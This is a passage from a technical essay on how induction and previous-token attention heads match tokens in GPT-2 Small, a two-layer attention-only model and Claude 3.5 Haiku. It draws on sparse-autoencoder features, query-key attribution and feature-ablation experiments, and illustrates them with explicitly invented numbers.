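Without transcoders, the trace would have stopped at L0M.88, L0M.1270 and L1M.23399, since all three are outputs of MLP layers. In the two-layer models without MLP layers, the induction head reads the current token from its embedding, which is the only record of the token in those models. In GPT-2 Small, according to this trace, head 5.1 reads both "Web" and "M" largely from the outputs of the first MLP layers. The head-level account still holds, but with an extra step: an MLP layer re-encodes the token before the attention head uses it.

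A test of the circuit's weights that multiplies the raw embedding of "Web" by the head's query matrix might show a weak match even if the head matches "Web" very well, because most of the signal in the running model arrives in another direction. The same may be true of the mark, since head 2.2 comes after MLP layers 0 and 1 and could copy their version of "Web" to the next position. The paper does not say which features head 2.2 reads at the first "Web".

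### Head 2.2 and the previous position

L2A.14876 and L2A.17608 activate mainly through head 2.2, which Ge and colleagues identify as a previous-token head. The paper does not explain how the two features differ or report whether they stay active when another token replaces "M". That test would distinguish a feature for any token after "Web" from a feature for the pair "WebM".

The concentration in one head contrasts with the "I follow Dave" feature in the same layer, which seemed to be spread over at least four heads. However, Kissane and colleagues compared decoder weights, while Ge's group measured what each head contributed on one text. A feature that several heads can write may still come mostly from one of them on a given text.

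Head 2.2 also has to attend to the previous position. The researchers expanded its attention score too, and attribute the high value at the previous token to a group of features in the output of attention layer 0 that carry information from the positional embeddings. This information could be enough because a head in GPT-2 cannot attend to positions after the current one, so its score only has to increase with position and be lower at the current position. If, to use invented numbers, the score rose by 2 points with each position and the current position got a penalty of 5, the previous position would receive about 83 per cent of the attention, even though no term in the score specifically represents "one back".

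A list of positional features does not show whether head 2.2 works this way. Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, examined an SAE trained on the sum of GPT-2 Small's token and positional embeddings, for texts of up to 128 tokens. Only about 50 of its roughly 24,000 features were positional. The first few positions had their own features, but each of the other positional features covered a range of positions, because neighbouring positional embeddings are very similar. If the features behind head 2.2 are equally broad, no single pair of them can pick out the position exactly one step back, so the head would have to use how strongly several of them are active. Chughtai and Lau caution that labelling such features one by one loses the geometry of the positional embedding, and head 2.2 may use that geometry.

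The researchers' printed formula omits the positional embedding. If they used it unchanged to compute the score of head 2.2, they could only have found positional information that had already passed through an earlier component, such as attention layer 0. They may have used more terms than they printed, because in the bracket example they attribute a head's attention mainly to a bias that the formula also omits.

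### The same pattern after "John"

The paper's analysis of the name task contains a second case of the same matching. At the second "John", an induction feature promotes "and", the word that followed the first "John", even though the next word is "gave". According to Ge and colleagues, the head behind this feature finds "and" by matching the two occurrences of "John", and the features at "and" include one that means "the previous token is John".

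This makes it less likely that "preceded by Web" is a peculiarity of one word. The researchers name 5.5 and 6.9 as the induction heads for this task, so the pattern is not confined to head 5.1. They link the preceding-token features to heads 2.2, 3.2 and 4.1, and report that the features closely match earlier findings about individual heads. Their list omits head 4.11, which Kissane's group labelled a previous-token head, and "4.1" could be a misprint for 4.11. The researchers call their summary of the name circuit non-rigorous and acknowledge that their analyses are specific to particular inputs and might not generalise.

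### No ablation, and no error terms

The paper, including its appendices, reports no experiment that removes L2A.14876 and L2A.17608 and measures where head 5.1 then attends. Ge and colleagues present the lack of interventions as an advantage. When an experimenter removes part of a model, later parts sometimes compensate, which makes the removed part look less important than it was. A sum over a fixed graph avoids this problem.

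That is a reasonable argument for tracing how "M" reaches the output, but it applies only weakly to the match. An experimenter could subtract the two features from the key of head 5.1 at the first "M", leave the rest of the stream alone, and recompute that head's attention weights. Later parts of the model could not affect the result. The trace alone shows that these features add to the score, but not whether the head would still attend to "M" without them.

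Another gap is that the researchers remove every error term from the graph before looking for a circuit. They do this because they cannot interpret the terms, but they note that the errors seem to help the model's performance. The dictionaries for attention layers 3 and 4 explain only 69 and 75 per cent of the variance, against 83 per cent for layer 2, so marks written by heads in those two layers, including head 4.11, would be harder to see. Head 2.2 may be the main source of the mark for head 5.1, or just the source that the dictionaries capture best.

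When preparing the dictionaries, the researchers deleted features active on fewer than one token in a million, reasoning that these were trivial responses to particular tokens in particular contexts. An "after X" feature is active about as often as the word X occurs, so this rule would delete the feature if X were rare enough. "Web" is common enough in internet text for its feature to survive. The researchers also retrained the decoders and rescaled the activations to counter shrinkage.

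### The repeated "in"

The prompt contains another repetition, which Ge and colleagues do not comment on. "Web" follows "Video in" the first time and "video in" the second. This makes the match at least two tokens long, and Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.1 specializes in long matches.

The features named in the trace describe only one token of the match. If the prompt began "Video for WebM support", the token at the second "Web" and the token before the first "M" would both still be "Web". Going by the labels alone, these pairs should therefore make the same contribution, but tests by Kissane's group suggest that most of head 5.1's attention would move away from "M".

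Both findings could be right. The "Web" pairs might be the largest terms but not be enough without a smaller contribution from "in", because the softmax responds so sharply. The dictionaries can evidently represent more than one preceding token, since the researchers describe a feature in the name task that gathers information from several tokens and indicates, at a later position, that an "[A] and [B]" phrase came before. L2A.14876 and L2A.17608 may also be narrower than their labels and respond more strongly to "in Web" than to "Web" alone. Or the match on "in" might be in the errors or the positional terms.

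Running the trace on the altered prompt would help tell these possibilities apart. If the two key features became weaker, their labels would be too broad. If they stayed the same while some other pair disappeared, that pair would be a candidate for the second part of the match. If the score fell with no change in any feature pair, the missing part would have to be in the terms the expansion leaves out.

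## Autoencoders trained on the keys and queries themselves

Ge and colleagues named the features that head 5.1 seems to match, but they never removed one. A smaller and probably earlier project removed a preceding-token feature from the keys of an induction head in a two-layer model, and induction on that token stopped.

Eoin Farrell's *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* describes a two-week project in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. It appeared on a personal website without peer review. The page has no byline, but a later post on the same site also appeared on the online forum LessWrong under Farrell's name. The page is also undated, but it is probably from December 2023. MATS scheduled a two-week research sprint for Neel Nanda's trainees as the second half of a training phase that ended on 22 December that year, though the write-up doesn't name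 the cohort.

### Features in the head's own space

The methods in the last two sections learn features of what a layer produces. Farrell trained one autoencoder on a single head's query vectors and another on its key vectors, after $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have acted on the residual stream. The score still splits into pairs of features, but the strength of a match between two features is now the dot product of their directions, with no weight matrices in between. In GPT-2 Small, a key has 64 numbers and the stream has 768, so the key autoencoder is trained only on what $W_K$ keeps. The disadvantage is that key features aren't directly connected to the rest of the model. A feature can show that a key contains "after lamp", but not which earlier component supplied it.

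### How a previous-token head finds the previous position

Farrell began with head 0.3, the previous-token head of a two-layer attention-only model, using texts of 128 tokens. Autoencoders with 128 features left some positions without a feature of their own. With 256 features, they covered more than 120 of the 128 positions.

Farrell tested how specific each feature was to a position by taking its 2,000 strongest activations from a test set of 500,000 tokens, with about 4,000 tokens for each position. For most features, all 2,000 came from a single position. For a few, they were split between two neighbouring positions, and about ten features had nothing to do with position.

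Throughout the text, the query feature for each position has a large dot product with the key feature for the position before it. For example, the query feature for position 40 matches the key feature for position 39. The head therefore works much like a lookup table. Its weights produce the offset by turning the positional embedding for 40 into a query that matches the key made from the embedding for 39, and no feature represents "one back" in general.

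The autoencoders learn one feature per position partly because of the method. The positional embedding for position 39 is the same vector in every text, so an autoencoder with enough features can easily give that vector its own. It would do so whether the model treats positions as separate items or as points along a smooth curve. The offset is stronger evidence about the head, because training two separate autoencoders would not by itself produce it.

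Head 0.3 also responds a little to the tokens themselves. One feature of its keys is active on word beginnings that are usually followed by a vowel, such as "scr", "gr" and "bl". The best-matching query feature is active on endings such as "ist", "er" and "ian". So the head may attend to the preceding token more strongly when the two tokens are pieces of one word, and the preceding-token information it writes would then be somewhat stronger too. Farrell points out that in such a simple model, one could probably find this without an autoencoder, by running every pair of tokens through the head's weights.

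In head 4.11 of GPT-2 Small, which Kissane's group also labelled a previous-token head, positions 0 and 1 always got clear features, but most other features were spread over 10 to 20 positions. Farrell varied the size of the autoencoder from 128 to 16,384 features, changed the sparsity penalty by a factor of a thousand and trained on up to 500 million activations, but never got sharper features. Head 2.2, which Ge and colleagues named as the source of "preceded by Web", gave similar results. But the reconstructed queries and keys of head 4.11 still reproduced its attention to the previous token very well.

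A head can find the exact previous position from such broad information, because a score can peak sharply even when each part of it changes slowly. Suppose that the key at position $s$ contains the numbers $s$ and $s^2$, and the query at position $p$ combines them into the score

$$6(p-1)\,s - 3s^2$$

These coefficients are invented. The score is highest at the previous position, $s = p-1$, and 3 points lower at the current position and two positions back. After the softmax, the previous position gets about 91 per cent of the attention. The head only needs a query and a key whose combined score peaks at the right position, and nothing here marks position 39 in particular.

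It is unknown whether GPT-2 Small does anything like this, and Farrell couldn't tell whether sharper features ought to exist. The model's positional embeddings do give a reason to expect broad features, since Chughtai and Lau found them to be very similar at neighbouring positions. Head 4.11 also reads the residual stream after four layers have changed it, whereas head 0.3 reads the embeddings directly. Neither result carries over to models with rotary embeddings.

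### "I am X" and "I follow X"

The induction head in the two-layer model is head 1.6, which happens to have the same number as the induction head Kissane's group studied in GELU-2L. Its query features usually represent the current token and its key features usually represent the preceding token, as K-composition predicts. For example, one query feature is active on an opening bracket, and one key feature is active on whatever follows a comma.

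Other features cover several related tokens. One key feature is active after "is", "are" and "become", and one query feature is active on both "home" and "space". Farrell describes features for sets such as "city", "island", "state" and "county". Across all the heads in the project, between 20 and nearly 100 per cent of the live features seemed interpretable, depending on the training settings.

Each autoencoder had 8,192 features, but only 1,050 query features and 215 key features were ever active. The vocabulary has far more tokens than that, so tokens must share features. Even so, the model still performed induction when Farrell ran it on a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated once, with the head's attention computed from the reconstructed queries and keys, though it gave the correct tokens slightly lower probabilities.

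Farrell's explanation is that each token activates several features, which together are specific enough to identify it. If one feature covers "is", "are" and "become" and another covers "is" and "was", a position with both active probably follows "is". This is plausible, and it would let a small dictionary handle rare tokens that have no feature of their own. But the test shows only that the autoencoders preserve the information the head needs, which they could do even if many of the labels were wrong.

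### Removing "I follow D"

The causal test uses the text "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D". The model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so induction at the final "D" predicts "urs". In the key at the first "urs", the most active feature is number 5992, "I follow D". Farrell recomputed the head's attention with different sets of key features:

| Attention computed from | Probability of "urs" |
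|---|---|
| the original model | 0.89 |
| all reconstructed features | 0.88 |
| all except "I follow D" | 0.008 |
| only "I follow D" | 0.78 |

This is the kind of experiment needed for the third link. The write-up reports the effect on the model's prediction, not on attention. But the change affects only the keys of head 1.6, and the model has no later layer that could compensate, so the lost probability must come from a change in where that head attends.

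The probability of "urs" can exaggerate differences because it passes through two softmaxes. Log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, undo the second softmax. Removing "I follow D" lowers the log-odds of "urs" by about 6.8, while removing everything else lowers them by only about 0.7, so the feature dominates on both scales.

A second test shows that the feature is not specific to "urs". Farrell took a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated once, put "D" at the same position in both copies, and subtracted the feature from all the keys in the first copy. The model became much worse at predicting the random token after the second "D" than at predicting the others. So the feature must have mattered for predicting an arbitrary token that followed "D", and little for predicting tokens that followed anything else. This is also good evidence for the first link, though for only one feature.

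The evidence that "I follow D" is enough by itself is weaker. On the random tokens, Farrell removed all the other features from the key after the first "D" and left the other keys unchanged. Farrell then had to multiply the activation of "I follow D" by five to restore a high probability for the right token.

A likely reason is that some of the other features add a similar amount to the score at every position. Such a shared amount cancels in the softmax, but not if it is missing from one position. Suppose that every key gets 6 points from these background features and that "I follow D" adds 8. At the second "D" there are 80 rival positions, so the right one gets

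$$\frac{e^{14}}{e^{14} + 80\,e^{6}} \approx 0.97$$

of the attention. Take the background away from the right position only, and its share falls to

$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8} + 80\,e^{6}} \approx 0.08$$

These numbers are also invented, but they show how one feature can account for the whole match and still fail when it is alone. They also cast doubt on the 0.78, because the write-up doesn't specify whether that run removed the other features only at "urs" or at every position. If it removed them everywhere, the rivals lost their background too, which would make "I follow D" look more sufficient than it is.

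Removing a feature often has much less effect than removing "I follow D" did. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make Google's Gemma models forget facts about biology. In one example, they set a feature about evolution and natural selection to zero in the residual stream, and the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. The answer changed only when they set the feature to about −18, far outside its normal range. A fact in the middle of an 18-layer model may reach the output by many routes, while the match in head 1.6 has only one, so the success with "I follow D" is weak evidence of how well such deletions would work in larger models.

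### A hundred active features

The key autoencoder for head 1.6 has an average of 92 active features at each position, and the query autoencoder has 110. This average, called the L0, is the standard measure of sparsity, and both values are well above the usual target of a few dozen or fewer. Even so, a single feature accounted for nearly all of the effect for "urs".

The L0 counts a feature with an activation of 0.01 the same as one with an activation of 10. It also doesn't reflect how the head uses the features. A key feature affects the score only if its direction matches something in the current query, so "I follow a comma" could be strongly active and contribute nothing when the query is "I am D". Features that add the same amount to the score at every position also count towards the L0, although they don't affect the attention. Farrell concludes that a high L0 may not be an obstacle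 to interpretation if only one or two features matter for the behaviour being studied. Counting how many features one must keep to preserve a match would be a more useful measure of how complicated it is.

But the high count also suggests that the labels are incomplete. With 92 of 215 live key features active at a typical position, the average feature is active at about 43 per cent of positions. A feature active only after D would be active far less often. A few features that are almost always on could account for some of the total, but not all of it. Many of the "I follow X" features must also be weakly active after other tokens, so their labels describe only their strongest activations.

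The autoencoder for the queries of head 5.1 in GPT-2 Small has an L0 of 91, so its list of activations is longer than the 64-number query it is supposed to simplify. The list can still help if one entry stands out, as with "D", but it is not a short description of the whole query.

Longer training might help. Farrell mostly used 200 to 400 million activations and suspected that two billion would silence the weak features. The penalty itself may be another cause. The usual penalty presses equally hard on weak and strong activations, so making it severe enough to remove the weak features also shrinks the strong one. In *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders*, the later post, Farrell replaced it with a sum of terms

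$$\frac{a}{a + \epsilon}$$

where $a$ is a feature's activation and $\epsilon$ a small constant. Each term is close to 1 for any strong activation, so the sum approximates the L0. It presses hard on weak features and hardly at all on strong ones. On the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, and with a further term to keep features alive, one version had an L0 that was 6 per cent lower and a reconstruction error that was 30 per cent lower than a reference autoencoder. Farrell did not report trying it on keys or queries.

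### The weaker result for head 5.1

Head 5.1 of GPT-2 Small had similar features, but the reconstruction worked less well. On the Dursley text, the share of the head's attention on "urs" fell from 0.63 to 0.13 with the reconstructed queries and keys. The model still did very well on repeated random tokens, but GPT-2 Small has other induction heads that could predict them, so that test is weak evidence about head 5.1.

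The drop in attention to "urs" from 0.63 to 0.13 looks worse than the underlying error. If the scores of the other positions stay the same, the score at "urs" only has to fall by about 2.4 points to cause it. If the match normally contributes 10 points, shrinking the query and key sides of the match by about 13 per cent each would be enough. An autoencoder can therefore represent the right match and still give a poor attention pattern.

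Training was also harder. In GPT-2 Small's heads, about 85 per cent of features usually died, and Farrell could prevent this only by letting the L0 rise to around 500. Induction heads attend by default to the token that marks the beginning of the text, and Farrell suspected that the autoencoders might not learn to represent this default properly if the training data rarely has that token in the first position.

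The autoencoders may also have learned features that never affect where the head attends, because they were trained to rebuild the whole query or key. *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* (Wynroe and Sharkey, 2024) instead trained dictionaries to rebuild attention patterns, and these needed only 2,400 features each. In a brief comparison, dictionaries that rebuilt the keys and queries directly needed about 16,000 features to give similarly good patterns. Those dictionaries covered all twelve heads of a layer, so the figures may not hold for a single head, but they suggest that Farrell's training objective wasted much of the autoencoders' capacity.

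Another possibility is specific to head 5.1, which Kissane and colleagues found needs at least two matching tokens. In this text only "D" matches exactly, since "Mrs" comes before it the first time and "Mr" the second. An attention of 0.63 is surprisingly high for a single match, so perhaps "Mrs" and "Mr" are similar enough to count as a partial second match. If so, the autoencoders could have kept the match on "D" and lost the weaker one. Removing features one at a time, as was done for head 1.6, could have tested this, but the write-up includes no such experiment on head 5.1.

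Farrell's exploratory work compared two induction heads in GPT-2 Small, 5.1 and 5.7, and found no clear difference between them. This doesn't conflict with the difference Kissane's group found, which was between 5.1 and 5.5. Still, labels such as "I am X" and "I follow X" did not indicate what makes head 5.1 require a long match.

Brief notes on head 9.9, the name-copying head, show another limit of reading pairs of features. In a sentence where the head should attend to "Mary" rather than "John", the best-matching pair was a key feature for first names and a query feature for text in which names have appeared. The same pair was also the best match at both mentions of "John", so it helps explain why the head attends to names but not why it prefers "Mary".

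### Where "I follow D" comes from

The second link, from a previous-token head to the preceding-token feature, is untested. Farrell suggests checking whether the induction head's key features connect to what previous-token heads write in the layer before.

In the two-layer model, this would take only a few matrix multiplications. Let $t$ be the embedding of "D". Head 0.3 writes $W_{OV}^{0.3}\,t$ to the next position, and the induction head's key matrix turns this into

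$$W_K^{1.6}\, W_{OV}^{0.3}\, t$$

apart from normalisation. If "I follow D" is the mark that head 0.3 leaves, this vector should point in nearly the same direction as the feature, and the corresponding vectors for most other tokens should not. Repeating the comparison for all 215 live key features would show how many of them have the same origin.

There is indirect evidence for the connection. When Farrell replaced head 0.3's attention pattern with its reconstruction, the induction head still worked. This shows that the reconstruction is good enough to support induction, but not that head 0.3 wrote "I follow D", because the other first-layer heads were still running. Head 1.6 may also rely on a head that attends to several earlier tokens, as two of the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied do. If so, some of head 1.6's "I follow X" features could combine the output of two heads,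 which might be one reason so many of them are weakly active where their labels don't apply.

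## "Aunt Sally" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Removing "I follow D" from the keys stopped induction in a two-layer model. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, is far larger, and many of its heads take part in induction. Kamath and colleagues gave it the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completes with "Sally". They found a preceding-token feature, "last token was Aunt", at the first "Sally". But they stopped the induction by removing different features, which they labelled "name of aunt/uncle", from the keys at that position.

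### What the earlier graph left out

A few months earlier, the same group had drawn an attribution graph for this text. The graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the first "Sally" to the final prediction of "Sally". This edge represents the copying, but it would look much the same whether the heads attended to "Sally" because it followed "Aunt" or because it was the only name in the text.

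The omission was deliberate, because fixed attention weights keep the graph linear, as in the first pass of the "WebM" trace. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* still draws its graphs this way, and notes that its exact effects leave out how features change the attention patterns. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the design to an image-generating diffusion model, also with frozen attention.

Kamath and colleagues wanted such graphs to also show which heads carried an edge and why those heads attended where they did. To explain the attention, they use the expansion into pairs of features, which they call query-key attribution, and list the pairs by size. In a large model, though, researchers first have to find the heads worth expanding.

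### Finding the heads behind an edge

Two transcoder features can be many layers apart, and information can take many routes between them. At each layer, it can go through any one of the heads or skip them all. With 12 heads per layer, that makes 13 choices, so there are 2,197 routes across three layers and about 138 billion across ten.

One backward pass through the model adds up all these routes, so the total takes little compute, but splitting it into separate routes becomes too computationally demanding. Cross-layer transcoders don't help, since their features can also be many layers apart.

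The solution is to put features in between, so that no edge crosses more than one attention layer. Kamath and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

- multi-token transcoders, which replace an attention layer with sparse units;
- SAEs on the output of each attention layer, added to the graph next to the transcoder features, much as in the "WebM" graph;
- SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, with edges only between neighbouring layers.

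They chose the residual-stream SAEs because the alternatives accumulate error. When each component has its own dictionary, the stream at a late layer is a sum of many earlier reconstructions, each slightly wrong, and the error terms end up dominating the graph. A residual-stream SAE reconstructs the whole stream at its own layer.

This choice makes the MLP layers harder to follow. Part of an edge between two neighbouring layers goes through attention, part through the MLP layer, and part straight along the residual stream. Transcoders had made the MLP part linear. Without them, the researchers rely on gradients, which describe the layer's behaviour only for inputs close to the given text. They warn that these attributions may be uninterpretable or specific to one prompt.

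For the attention part, they compute a head loading for each head $h$:

$$\ell_h = A_h\; a_s\, a_t \left( v_t^{\top}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s \right)$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target features, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their decoder directions, and $A_h$ is the head's attention from the target position to the source position. The attention part of the edge is the sum of the loadings of all the heads in the layer.

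This example of how the formula picks out a head uses a "Sally" feature with an activation of 5 and a "say Sally" feature with an activation of 4. These activations and the other numbers in the table are invented. "Copying strength" is the quantity in brackets in the formula.

| Head | Attention to "Sally" | Copying strength | Head loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 5.40 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
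| C | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Head A carries 87 per cent of the attention part of this edge. Head B is better at copying "Sally" but hardly attends to it, while head C attends to it but copies something else. The next step would be to expand head A's attention score.

The formula uses decoder directions at both ends because the SAE's encoder is not part of the model's own computation. A head loading therefore measures how far the head's output points in the target feature's direction. It is not a share of the target's activation, so it isn't comparable to the percentages Ge and colleagues gave for "WebM".

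Many heads may share an edge, even across a single layer. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, report that dozens of attention components can affect one edge in an attribution graph. They further trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model with a penalty on the number of attention connections. Only 0.22 per cent of the connections stayed active, while the loss barely changed (3.50 against 3.48). When the model had to copy a string of letters, 90 per cent of its behaviour came from far fewer heads than in the original, and those heads attended in the usual induction pattern.

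So a model can copy well without spreading copying over many heads. But the extra training changed the model, and the few heads it left active may not be the ones that mattered most before. To understand a model like Haiku, researchers still have to study the heads it already has.

### From "Aunt" to "last token was Aunt"

In the graph for "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues examined all the edges between the first "Aunt" and the first "Sally". Most of them connect an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature, and the head loadings show that nearly all the strong ones go through the same subset of heads. These edges are the link from previous-token heads to preceding-token features.

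It also fits what the group expected. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah describes a previous-token head as turning each feature X into a corresponding feature prev(X), "the previous token was X". "Aunt" and "last token was Aunt" would be one such pair. Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like remarks at a lab meeting, so the note is more a statement of the hypothesis than a test of it.

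Surprisingly, the attention scores of these heads seem to come mostly from a "first name" feature in the query and a "title preceding name" feature in the key, which is active on words like "Mr." and "Aunt". The heads seem to attend to "Aunt" because it is the sort of word that comes before a name, whereas Farrell's head 0.3 attended to the previous token because of its position, with only a small influence from the tokens themselves.

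That is enough in this text because "Aunt" is the only title before "Sally". In "Uncle Bob and Aunt Sally", the query at "Sally" would match "Uncle" as well as "Aunt". Kamath and colleagues say that they ignored position and that it probably matters here, since "Sally" ought to attend to the most recent title. If the score did not distinguish the two titles, the head would write a mixture of "last token was Uncle" and "last token was Aunt" at "Sally".

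A match between names and titles also can't explain induction on random tokens, which contain no names or titles. Either other heads mark the preceding token in those texts, or the same heads do so using position. The researchers name the heads after what they do on this prompt and expect them to do other things elsewhere. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool for investigating heads in large models, based on the idea that one should examine a unit's behaviour across the whole range of the data. Such a study could show whether these heads generally attend to the preceding token.

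The label "last token was Aunt" is the evidence that this is a preceding-token feature. The researchers don't report changing "Sally" to another word to see whether the feature stays active. Farrell ran the equivalent test for "I follow D" by putting random tokens after "D".

### Why the later heads attend to "Sally"

In the other half of the circuit, a small set of heads carries information from "Sally" features at the first "Sally" to the second "Aunt", at the end of the text. There it feeds into "say Sally" features and the prediction itself. According to Kamath and colleagues, the attention scores of these heads combine two heuristics, attending to any name and attending to the names of aunts or uncles.

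K-composition predicts something more exact. In Olah's version, if the query token is X, the head should attend to a key preceded by X. Going by their labels, the key features in Haiku are less specific than that:

| Key feature | "Sally" in "Aunt Sally" | "Bob" in "Uncle Bob" | "Sally" in "my friend Sally" |
|---|---|---|---|
| last token was Aunt | active | inactive | inactive |
| name of aunt/uncle | active | active | inactive |
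| any name | active | active | active |

In a text with both an Uncle Bob and an Aunt Sally, the two heuristics alone would give both names a high score. The heuristics help explain why the model returns to "Sally" rather than to "visiting", but not how it could choose the right relative. The "Aunt Sally" text has only one relative and one name, so it doesn't require the exact comparison. Even if a head could make that comparison, it might barely show in the list of pairs.

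The paper's text also doesn't show how "last token was Aunt" relates to "name of aunt/uncle". There are at least two possibilities. An MLP layer at "Sally" could combine "last token was Aunt" with a first-name feature to produce "name of aunt/uncle". The preceding-token feature would then be an intermediate step, and the usual account would need only an extra conversion between the two heads. Alternatively, a head could carry information from "Aunt" directly into "name of aunt/uncle", in which case "last token was Aunt" might play no part in this prediction.

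Deleting the "last token was Aunt" feature at "Sally" and checking whether the "name of aunt/uncle" feature disappears would help decide between them. Attribution alone may not help, because graphs built from residual-stream SAEs are least reliable for conversions in MLP layers.

### Removing the features from the keys

For the causal test, the researchers selected the heads with high loadings between the first "Sally" and the second "Aunt", roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. In GPT-2 Small, the same proportion would be 4 to 14 heads. They rescaled the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only on the key side of the selected heads.

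Removing the features eliminated induction, and the model predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". The values were unchanged, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. The intervention must therefore have worked by changing where the heads attended. The model still completed "Aunt" with a plausible name, so the intervention removed the information about this particular aunt without damaging the model's predictions in general.

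Unlike the trace for "WebM", this one included a test in which the researchers removed a key-side feature, "name of aunt/uncle". The result shows that key-side features can be necessary for induction in a commercial model. It is weaker evidence about preceding-token features, because "name of aunt/uncle" may not get its information from "Aunt", and the researchers report no similar test for "last token was Aunt".

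It also matters how far they had to scale the features. Kamath and colleagues write that removing the features is enough to stop induction, but the caption to their results describes induction stopping as they steer negatively, which could mean a scale below zero. A negative scale turns a feature's contribution into a penalty, so even a minor feature can look necessary if the scale is negative enough. Suppose that "Sally" has a score of 10 and its only rival has 7, and that the "name of aunt/uncle" pair supplies 2 of the 10 points. Deleting the pair lowers the score to 8, and "Sally" still gets 73 per cent of the attention. Reversing the pair's sign lowers the score to 6, and "Sally" gets 27 per cent.

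### When other heads take over

The researchers suspect they had to change so many heads because other heads compensate. When one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer that had been attending elsewhere may start attending to it. They call this the "hydra head" effect.

To test this, they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they were not steering at their values from the original run. They then needed to steer fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. The frozen heads still copied whatever they had copied from "Sally" in the original run, but that wasn't enough to preserve the prediction. So most of the heads in the larger group seem to matter mainly as substitutes.

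Kamath and colleagues leave a fuller study for later. Still, the result bears on an argument by Ge and colleagues, who objected to interventions because compensation makes a removed part look less important than it was. Freezing the other heads prevents them from compensating while still testing what the removed features do, though MLP layers can still respond to the change and compensate.

The two-head account describes one head that marks and one that matches. In Haiku, a set of heads does each job, so "the induction head" doesn't refer to a single head. The heads that matter in the intact model may also differ from those that matter after an intervention.

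### Two matches in "Aunt Mary Sue"

With a slightly longer name, Haiku's attention is closer to the textbook match. If the aunt is called "Aunt Mary Sue" and the text ends in "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". In the attention scores, "Mary" features on the query side pair with "token after Mary" features on the key side. K-composition predicts this pairing of current-token and preceding-token features.

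A separate pair contributes as well: "name of aunt/uncle" features in the query with "name of aunt/uncle" features in the key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", are weak. With invented numbers for the contributions to the score at "Sue", the pattern looks like this:

| Query feature | Key: "token after Mary" | Key: "name of aunt/uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 5 | 0 |
| "name of aunt/uncle" | 0 | 4 |

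If the head compared the query and the key along a single direction, every entry in the matrix would be a number for its row times a number for its column. The matrix would then have rank one, and two large entries on the diagonal would force large entries in the other corners. Because the diagonal entries are strong and the cross terms are weak, the matrix has a rank of at least two, which means the score adds up at least two separate comparisons.

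The pair "name of aunt/uncle" may stand in for a second matching token. Olah expects induction heads to compare longer stretches too. If the query token follows Y, the head should attend to a key that had Y two tokens back. In "Aunt Mary", the token before "Mary" is "Aunt", and the token two places before "Sue" is also "Aunt". A literal version of this rule would use a feature such as "two after Aunt". The researchers instead found a feature indicating that both tokens belong to a relative's name, which is similar in this text but would also match "Uncle". Head 5.1 of GPT-2 Small, which needs two matching tokens, might combine its matches in a similar way.

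Some other mechanism also has to write "token after Mary" at "Sue". The heads that marked "Sally" in the shorter text attended to a title, which "Mary" is not. If the heads at "Sue" relied only on matching a name to a title, they would skip "Mary" and attend to "Aunt" again. So either different heads write the mark here, or position matters more than the list of pairs suggests.

Experiments on artificial heads make separate comparisons more plausible. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained single attention heads to find the one item in a list that matched a query on two independent properties. When a head had enough dimensions for both properties, it compared each one mainly with itself, and the cross terms were small. When it had too few, the properties overlapped and cross terms appeared. When the researchers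 swapped the parts of two keys that encoded both properties, all the attention moved from one item to the other.

The weak cross terms in Haiku therefore seem to come from heads with room for several matches. But Lee's group knew the two properties in advance, while Kamath and colleagues call their own picture of "Aunt Mary Sue" a dramatic oversimplification. They see several other contributions, including one from the query-side bias paired with features for names in general, which suggests that the heads tend to attend to names regardless of the current token.

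### Results that contradicted a guess

The researchers expected a particular answer on the "Aunt Sally" prompt. On some other prompts the method did not return the answer they expected, which makes it more convincing than if it had always done so.

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they didn't. The same pair of features, "yellow" and "banana", raised the attention score in the first set and lowered it in the second. The researchers had guessed that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

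They tested this by strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries of those heads. The attention shifted as predicted, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of even a single head could reverse the answer, whereas they had to change many heads for "Aunt Sally". Similar tests worked on the French for "the opposite of small" and on a multiple-choice question.

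These results are good evidence that large feature pairs often affect attention, but the researchers still haven't tested the preceding-token feature in "Aunt Sally".

### Competition between positions

Kamath and colleagues have attributions, including negative ones, for every position that competes in the softmax. They have no automatic way to pick out what matters in the comparison, so they have to inspect it by hand.

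The pair that adds most to a token's score may not be the decisive one. In a text that mentions "Tom" and "Aunt Sally", for example, "any name" might add 6 points to both names and "name of aunt/uncle" might add 4 to "Sally" only. If twelve other tokens have scores of zero, "Sally" gets 98 per cent of the attention. Its share falls to 81 per cent without the "any name" contribution, but to 49 per cent, level with "Tom", without the smaller "name of aunt/uncle" contribution. "Any name" raises both names above the other words, but only "name of aunt/uncle" separates "Sally" from "Tom".

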